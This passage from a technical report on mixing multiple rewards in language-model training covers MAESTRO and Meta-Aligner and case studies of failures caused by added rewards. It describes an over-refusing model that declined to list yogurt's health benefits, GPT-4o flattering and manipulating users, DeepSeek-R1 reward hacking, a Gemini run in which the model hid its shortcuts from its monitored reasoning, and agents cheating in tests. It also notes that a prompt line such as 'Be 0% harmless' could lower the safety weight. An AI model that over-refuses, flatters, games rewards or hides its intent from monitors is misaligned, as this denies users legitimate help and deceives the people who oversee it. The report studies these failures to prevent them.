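4. applies the DPO loss, with the higher total as the chosen response.

The MO-ODPO experiments used two small versions of PaLM 2. With a comparable amount of training, MO-ODPO's Pareto front lay outside those of averaged reinforcement-learning specialists and two other methods that put the conditions in the prompt. Averaged online-DPO specialists scored higher on each single reward, but MO-ODPO gave better compromises between the rewards. With Gemini 1.0 Ultra as judge, MO-ODPO beat each method it was compared with by 3 to 15 per cent.

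The DPO loss uses only the order of the two totals, so changing the weights has an abrupt effect on any one prompt. In the earlier example, A's total is 2(1 − w) and B's is 1, where w is the weight on safety, so every comparison favours A at w = 0.49 and B at w = 0.51. The front can still be smooth across many prompts, because prompts switch at different weights. Reinforcement learning on the weighted sum would shift the odds gradually even within a prompt.

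The results also depend on which weights the policy is trained on. Gupta and colleagues draw them from a Dirichlet distribution with parameter α. When α is below 1, the draws fall near the extremes; at 1 they are spread evenly, and above 1 they cluster near equal weights. With a low α, the dialogue model could be helpful or harmless but could not balance the two. With a high α, the summarisation model produced much the same summaries whatever the weights.

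### Letting an adversary choose the training weights

Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, let the distribution adapt during training. Their method, MAESTRO, writes a prefix such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful" and trains the policy with PPO on the weighted sum. An adversary controls the Dirichlet parameters:

$$\max_{\theta}\;\min_{\alpha}\;\mathbb{E}_{w\sim\mathrm{Dir}(\alpha)}\Big[\sum_i w_i\,J_i(\theta;w)\Big]$$

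Here J_i(θ; w) is the policy's average score on reward i when the prompt includes weights w. In each round, the adversary scores eight responses and shifts α towards weights that produced low totals. The policy then trains on 64 responses with weights drawn from the new distribution.

A low total doesn't always mean that the policy needs more practice. In the earlier example, the best possible total is 2 when only preference counts and 1 when only safety does, so an adversary using raw scores would shift weight towards safety even against a perfect policy. Lee and colleagues reduce this problem by giving the adversary each response's approximate rank within the batch. But however good the policy is, a response that compromises between opposed aims will tend to rank below a specialised response on each aim. The shortfall from the best achievable total would be a better guide, though nobody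 knows that total in advance.

The table compares MAESTRO with averaged specialists and three other methods on LLaMA-2-7B, using prompts from BeaverTails. Bone Soups averages specialists trained on mixed rewards, Panacea builds the preference weights into adapter layers, and Rewards-in-Context writes target scores into the prompt. The middle columns give the area of outcomes that each method's front covers, where larger is better. The last column gives each method's weighted score at the setting where it did worst.

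| Method | GPU-hours | Area, harmless and helpful | Area, humorous and helpful | Worst setting, harmless and helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged specialists | 18.5 | 8.8 | 5.5 | 0.29 |
| Bone Soups | At least 18.8 | 9.5 | 7.0 | 0.41 |
| Panacea | 20.4 | 7.7 | 4.5 | 0.32 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 20.1 | 6.6 | 4.5 | 0.02 |
| MAESTRO | 9.0 | 10.6 | 8.9 | 0.76 |

MAESTRO still performed better when reward models not used in training rescored the responses from the harmlessness and helpfulness task. The adversary's advantage over three fixed distributions depended on the objectives. It was modest when harmlessness was paired with helpfulness and larger when humour was paired with helpfulness. The fixed distribution that worked best for the first pair worked worst for the second. On summaries, where the two rewards hardly conflicted, MAESTRO and Bone Soups covered almost the same area.

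The researchers also tried to reproduce MO-ODPO on LLaMA-2-7B, but the model's responses barely changed when the objective weights changed. They suspect the method needs a starting model that already responds well to such instructions.

### Weights that a network learns for each prompt

*Meta-Aligner* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) replaces random training weights with a small network that proposes weights for each prompt. The policy responds under those weights and is trained to imitate the 70 per cent of responses with the highest rewards. The network is then trained to propose weights that make those responses more likely, while staying fairly close to weights calculated from the reward scores. After training, a person can supply other weights.

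The ablation gives some support for learning the weights. Learned weights did best, but weights taken directly from the reward scores did worse than random ones. On a dialogue task with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, the method's Pareto fronts were generally outside those of averaged specialist models. On summaries with a 0.6-billion-parameter model, the two methods' fronts were close for one pair of rewards.

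The design restricts what the dial can do. The policy converts the weights into a vector g(w) and adds it to h just before the output head W, so the logits become

$$W^{\top}\big(h+g(w)\big)=W^{\top}h+W^{\top}g(w)$$

The last term doesn't depend on the prompt or the words so far, so a given setting of the weights changes a token's logit by the same amount in every context. The weights can make "sorry" more likely in general, but they can't raise its logit more after a dangerous question than after a harmless one.

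### Training runs, memory and speed

The table compares what each method needs to handle two rewards, excluding reward models and preference data. Lee and colleagues trained 11 separate policies with ordinary reinforcement learning to cover 11 weightings, which took 102 GPU-hours. Shen and colleagues measured the figures for heads and guided decoding on a 7-billion-parameter model.

| Method | Policies to train | Extra memory in use | Extra time per response |
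|---|---|---|---|
| One policy per weighting | 11 for 11 weightings | A policy for each weighting | None |
| Averaged parameters | 2 | The second specialist's parameters | None once averaged |
| Separate heads | 1 | 7% | 13% |
| Weights in the prompt | 1 | None | A short prefix to read |
| Guided decoding | None | A reward model | About 4 times as long in total |

A developer who settles on one weighting can average the heads' matrices once and avoid the overhead of separate heads. But each weighting needs its own averaged model, which is awkward when many users want different weightings at the same time. Specifying the weighting in the prompt lets one model serve everyone, and for most products this will probably matter more than the cost of training.

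### Should a user be able to turn down safety?

There is a case for letting users adjust some weights, because a reward model can be wrong. At high harmlessness weights, policies that Lee and colleagues trained on Anthropic's dialogues refused to list the health benefits of yogurt, because the harmlessness reward model favoured that refusal. A user could correct for this error by lowering the weight. But much of a safety reward protects people other than the user, and they have no say in the setting. A developer therefore has good reason to let users adjust humour or detail freely while keeping control of safety.

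The harmlessness weight is also a poor safety standard, because models trained with different methods can behave differently at the same weight. When asked how to get a bank job with a fake identity, with the weight set to 0.2, a model trained with MO-ODPO advised against it and listed the risks, while one trained with reinforcement learning suggested writing a fake CV. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that weights can guide outcomes but cannot guarantee them.

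Fixing the safety weight while users change the others isn't enough. In the earlier example, a safety weight of 3.63 held the unsafe answer to 5.0 per cent. If a user doubled the weight on preference, that share would rise to 14.7 per cent. When the weights must add up to 1, a developer can instead reserve a minimum m for safety and let the user's dial u, between 0 and 1, control the rest:

$$w_{\mathrm{safety}}=m+(1-m)\,u$$

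This caps the combined weight of the other signals at 1 − m. If training also draws its weights from this range, the policy is never trained with a harmlessness weight below m. As with any weight, the developer still has to find an m that keeps harm low enough, and a firm limit on harm would need the constrained methods described earlier.

For averaged models, Rame and colleagues favour "personalization within bounds", with the bounds set by models trained on carefully inspected rewards. If their first condition held for the safety reward, an average of specialists that each met a minimum average score would meet it too, but this can't be assumed. Mixing logits can also make unsafe answers more likely. Suppose each response is a single token and A is the unsafe answer. One head gives A, B and C probabilities of 5, 94 and 1 per cent, and another gives them 5, 1 and 94 per cent. Mixing their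 logits equally raises A's probability to 20.5 per cent, because each head gives a low probability to the other's most likely answer. Developers therefore need to test intermediate settings as well as the extremes. MAH-DPO's experiments included no harmlessness reward, so they don't show how its mixtures would affect safety.

Another problem with putting the weights in the prompt is that a user can type "Be 0% harmless" into an ordinary message. A policy trained to follow such text might do so even if the developer's prefix specifies more safety. Neither prompt-based paper reports testing this. With averaged parameters or separate heads, the developer sets the weights outside the text, so a user's message cannot change them.

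## What has gone wrong when an added reward was mixed in?

Adding a reward can change a model in ways nobody intended, even when only the developer can set the weights. OpenAI, DeepSeek and Google have described such cases. They measured the changes in behaviour, but much of what they wrote about the causes is inference.

### User approval and flattery in GPT-4o

OpenAI trains the models in ChatGPT on several rewards at once, such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the responses. In April 2025, it added a reward based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons as part of an update to GPT-4o. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

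The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI had noticed a problem, and late that night it changed the model's system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users and attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

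In its longer account, published on 2 May, OpenAI says it believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward, which had been limiting flattery, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift because it can favour agreeable responses. The company calls this an early assessment. The same update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and OpenAI had seen memory make flattery worse in some cases. It published no ablation, meaning a comparison with a model trained in the same way but without the new reward, and didn't reveal the reward weights or what the primary reward measured. The account is plausible, but outsiders can't tell how much of the flattery came from the thumbs reward.

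The added signal was itself human approval, so it gave more weight to what people like, whereas other auxiliary rewards often correct for it. A thumbs-up also carries less information than a comparison, because the user normally rates one response without seeing a more candid alternative.

OpenAI says each change had looked beneficial individually. But several tolerable changes can add up to a bad one. For example, suppose the primary reward scores a candid response 1 point above a flattering one, and three changes each favour the flattering response by 0.4 points. The reference model gives the two responses equal probability, and β is 0.1.

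| Changes included | Candid response's lead | Share of flattering responses |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 0.005% |
| Any one | 0.6 | 0.25% |
| Any two | 0.2 | 11.9% |
| All three | −0.2 | 88.1% |

Testing each change separately would reveal almost nothing about this problem. OpenAI tests many adjustments separately before combining them. It also tested the combined model before release, but those tests did not detect the problem either.

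The automated evaluations generally looked good, but none of those used to approve a release measured flattery. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new model. Such trials use thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings among their measures, so OpenAI was partly judging the model by the signal it had just trained the model to raise. It could expect a good result whether or not the answers had improved. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the users' response, and later called this the wrong decision. It has since said that problems of this kind can block a release, and that it is adding tests for flattery to its release process.

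### A reward meant for one personality

OpenAI traced a rise in ChatGPT's mentions of goblins and gremlins to a training reward that reinforced the style of its "Nerdy" personality, which was instructed to use language playfully. The Deep Feed (2026) reports that after the release of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, mentions of "goblin" rose by 175 per cent and of "gremlin" by 52 per cent. By GPT-5.4, the Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5 per cent of traffic but 66.7 per cent of the mentions of "goblin", making the word about 78 times as common there as in other traffic.

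To find the source of the creature words, OpenAI compared reinforcement learning responses that contained them with responses that didn't. Gizmodo's *The goblins came back to haunt us* reports that one reward scored the responses with creatures higher than otherwise similar ones. This is better evidence than OpenAI offered for GPT-4o, because OpenAI tested the suspect reward directly.

The habit also spread beyond the personality, because some of the model's outputs went into later fine-tuning data and taught the habit to models whose outputs the reward had never scored. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from*, the company retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. But GPT-5.5 was already in training, and it mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 did, although it never offered the Nerdy personality.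 A developer who removes a faulty reward therefore also has to remove the data that the reward helped to produce.

### The fragile part of DeepSeek-R1's mixture

DeepSeek expected trouble from learned rewards and designed its training around them. It trained R1-Zero on correctness and format alone, with equal weights, because it had seen policies exploit neural reward models during large-scale reinforcement learning. The last stage for R1 then mixed several sources:

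$$R = \underbrace{R_{\text{accuracy}} + R_{\text{format}}}_{\text{reasoning prompts}} + \underbrace{R_{\text{model}} + R_{\text{format}}}_{\text{general prompts}} + R_{\text{language}}$$

Reasoning prompts use the first group of terms, and general prompts use the second. R_model comes from either the helpfulness or the safety model. The language term applies to every prompt.

The language reward slightly lowered coding scores in a test on a 7-billion-parameter model, while mathematics scores stayed about the same. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the model's reasoning gradually mixed more languages without the reward but stayed consistent with it. DeepSeek kept the reward because people find the output easier to read. GRPO's normalisation may explain part of the drop in coding scores, because the language term alone determines the update when every response to a problem is wrong but correctly formatted.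 The paper reports no test of this explanation.

The helpfulness reward caused more concern. Its score rose during training while the model's results on Codeforces, a set of competitive programming problems, fell. DeepSeek called this reward hacking, so it limited the preference rewards to the last 400 steps. The pairs used to train the helpfulness reward came from another model's judgements, so the policy was probably learning to exploit those judgements more than people's.

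The graph of those two trends doesn't establish the cause. The helpfulness model never scored programming problems, so a fall on Codeforces can't show that the responses it did score got worse. The fall might instead be interference, where updates for general prompts damage the weights the model needs for code. Human ratings of the general responses at several points in training would help distinguish the two explanations, as would a run of the same length without the preference reward. DeepSeek's precaution makes sense under either explanation.

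The time limit probably restrained the policy in the way a KL penalty usually does. DeepSeek set the KL coefficient β to 0.001 in the first stage of reinforcement learning and replaced the reference model with the current policy every 400 steps. It says the second stage kept most of these settings. At that β, a difference of 0.01 in reward multiplies a response's odds by about 22,000 at the optimum, so the penalty would hardly restrain the policy. Stopping after 400 steps limits how far the policy can move, but less precisely than the targets that Moskovitz and colleagues set for each reward.

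### A penalty that reached the model's reasoning

Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a Google training run in which an added penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally covered the model's written reasoning as well as its solution. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the details from the model's safety report, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). The run was small, and no production model came from it.

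Over the run, the frequency of words associated with cheating fell by 61 per cent, while features of the solutions that suggest cheating became 26 per cent more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took but did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

If the features track the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there would have been 126 at the end. Those the model didn't mention would have risen from about 11 to 46, while those it discussed openly would have fallen from about 89 to 80, a drop of only 10 per cent. Cheating words fell by more than half, which suggests that the model also wrote less about the shortcuts it still mentioned, or described them in other terms. Someone who monitored only those words would have concluded that cheating had fallen just as much.

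Google infers that the penalty caused the change in wording. Some evidence for this comes from a comparable run in which the grader could no longer see the model's thoughts, and the model's talk of cheating stayed roughly constant. The comparison does less to explain why the solutions showed more signs of cheating, since a policy can also find more shortcuts simply because training continues. Google analysed an existing run rather than conducting a controlled experiment.

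OpenAI's earlier *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) supports the explanation. It reports that penalising a model's "bad thoughts" left most of the misbehaviour in place and led the model to hide its intent. Google now avoids training directly against its monitors or using their output as a training signal, according to a passage from the safety report quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Gemini 4 Argon*. DeepSeek-R1's safety reward deliberately scored the reasoning along with the answer, so it could have created similar pressure to hide intent.

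### Why the easiest reward takes over

Reinforcement learning makes any behavior that raises the total reward more common, and a policy finds some changes much more easily than others. Agreeing with a user takes less skill than correcting one, and leaving a shortcut out of the written reasoning is easier than solving the problem properly. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, calls traits such as wordiness and deferential formatting "survivor features", which still affect the score after complex preferences have been reduced to a single number.

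Adding a reward also changes the effective weight of the rewards already there, even if their coefficients stay the same. Suppose a primary reward and an added one vary equally within each group of responses, and their correlation is c. When GRPO normalises the sum, the primary reward's correlation with the advantage is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1+c}{2}}$$

With the primary reward alone, this correlation would be 1. Adding an unrelated second reward lowers it to 0.71, and adding one that has a correlation of −0.5 with the primary reward lowers it to 0.50. OpenAI did not say which algorithm it used for GPT-4o, but this is one way a primary reward can lose influence without anyone reducing its weight.

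Li and colleagues count a policy's collapse onto an easy auxiliary reward as hacking only when an honest attempt would be worth more to the developer. In the model they use for their proof, a shortcut earns the auxiliary reward, and an honest attempt earns the primary reward with probability ρ. If the developer really values the primary reward at w_P and the auxiliary reward at w_A, the honest attempt is worth ρw_P and the shortcut is worth w_A, so the collapse is hacking only when ρw_P is greater than w_A. If w_P is 0.9 and w_A is 0.1, honest attempts have to succeed more than one time in nine. Below that rate, the shortcut is the better choice by the developer's own values, and the developer should reconsider those values or make the task easier.

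This kind of failure is hard to catch because it can appear late in training. In the same study, standard methods first made honest attempts more common and only later shifted to the shortcut, so a short trial run would have looked encouraging. *What Broke & Why* reports a similar pattern in its search agent, which was trained on a weighted sum of five rewards. Around step 1,302, accuracy began to fall while the scores for the agent's behaviour were still rising.

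Recovery can also be difficult. Yuan and colleagues point out that once most of a policy's responses rely on shortcuts, few of the remaining samples carry information about the neglected reward. A developer who notices late may have to return to an earlier saved version, because increasing the neglected reward's weight does little if the policy's responses almost never earn it.

No choice of weights removes the danger entirely. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates a 2022 definition, under which two rewards are hackable if some change of policy raises the first and lowers the second. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates a theorem that, if a developer can adjust the policy slightly in any direction, two rewards that each distinguish between policies are unhackable only if they rank all policies in the same order. A combined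 reward that differs from what the developer wants by more than a change of scale will almost always rank some policies differently.

The definition is very strict, though. In this report's running example, a policy that always gives the thorough unsafe answer A scores higher on preference and lower on safety than one that always gives the safe answer B. The two rewards are therefore hackable with respect to each other, although neither contains an error. The theorem also guarantees only that a bad switch between policies exists, and training may never make it.

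The result is more hopeful for a finite set of policies. Under a mild condition, there is always a different reward that can safely replace the true one. The proof in *Repairing Reward Functions* relies on comparing only two policies, the reference model and the trained one. Developers are in a similar position when they choose among a few saved versions of a model. They need a measure they can trust for the versions they might release, but it doesn't have to be right about every possible policy.

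### Checks for each case

The most direct way to check an added reward is to score pairs of responses that differ only in the suspect trait. The table lists this and other suggested checks for the four cases. The developers reported doing only two of them, the word comparison in the Nerdy case and the Codeforces tests.

| Case | Check on the reward itself | Check on the trained model |
|---|---|---|
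| GPT-4o | Score matched candid and flattering answers | Test for flattery, and compare with a run without the thumbs reward |
| Nerdy personality | Score matched answers with and without creature words | Compare word frequencies with the previous model's |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Compare its scores with human ratings as training continues | Track Codeforces, and compare with a run without the preference reward |
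| Gemini run | Change only the reasoning and confirm that the reward stays the same | Count shortcuts in the solutions, whether or not the reasoning mentions them |

OpenAI could have scored matched pairs with the thumbs reward before the update, since scoring takes no training and OpenAI had already discussed the risk of flattery in GPT-4o. Nobody would have thought to test for goblins in advance, so a comparison of word frequencies has to come first in that case to identify what to test.

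With standard statistical methods, a test for flattery needs only about 435 prompts per model to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in flattering answers from 5 to 10 per cent. The graders should not see the thumbs data or use a model trained on it, since either could bring the same bias into the test.

The run without the added reward is the most expensive check in the table, and the only one that shows how much the reward contributed. Using a smaller model is cheaper, but the result may not hold for a larger one. In Li and colleagues' experiments, the same reward weight ruined one model and did little harm to a larger one. When an update includes several changes, the developer can test the full combination with one change left out at a time. In the calculation for GPT-4o, leaving out any one of the three changes cuts the flattering share from 88.1 to 11.9 per cent, an effect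 that testing each change alone would miss.

The check for the Gemini run is the easiest to automate. A developer can take a finished solution, replace the reasoning with text that openly describes a shortcut, and score it again. If the reward changes, the grader's input includes the reasoning.

Tests of finished models now measure reward hacking directly. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports results from the safety company Gray Swan on how often AI agents cheat across 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8 per cent, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had a rate of 4.1 per cent. Models from several other developers, including Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, had rates above 10 per cent. At a rate of 4.1 per cent, an agent with 50 opportunities to cheat each day would do so about twice. These rates can't show which training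 reward led a model to cheat, so developers still need to test the rewards separately.
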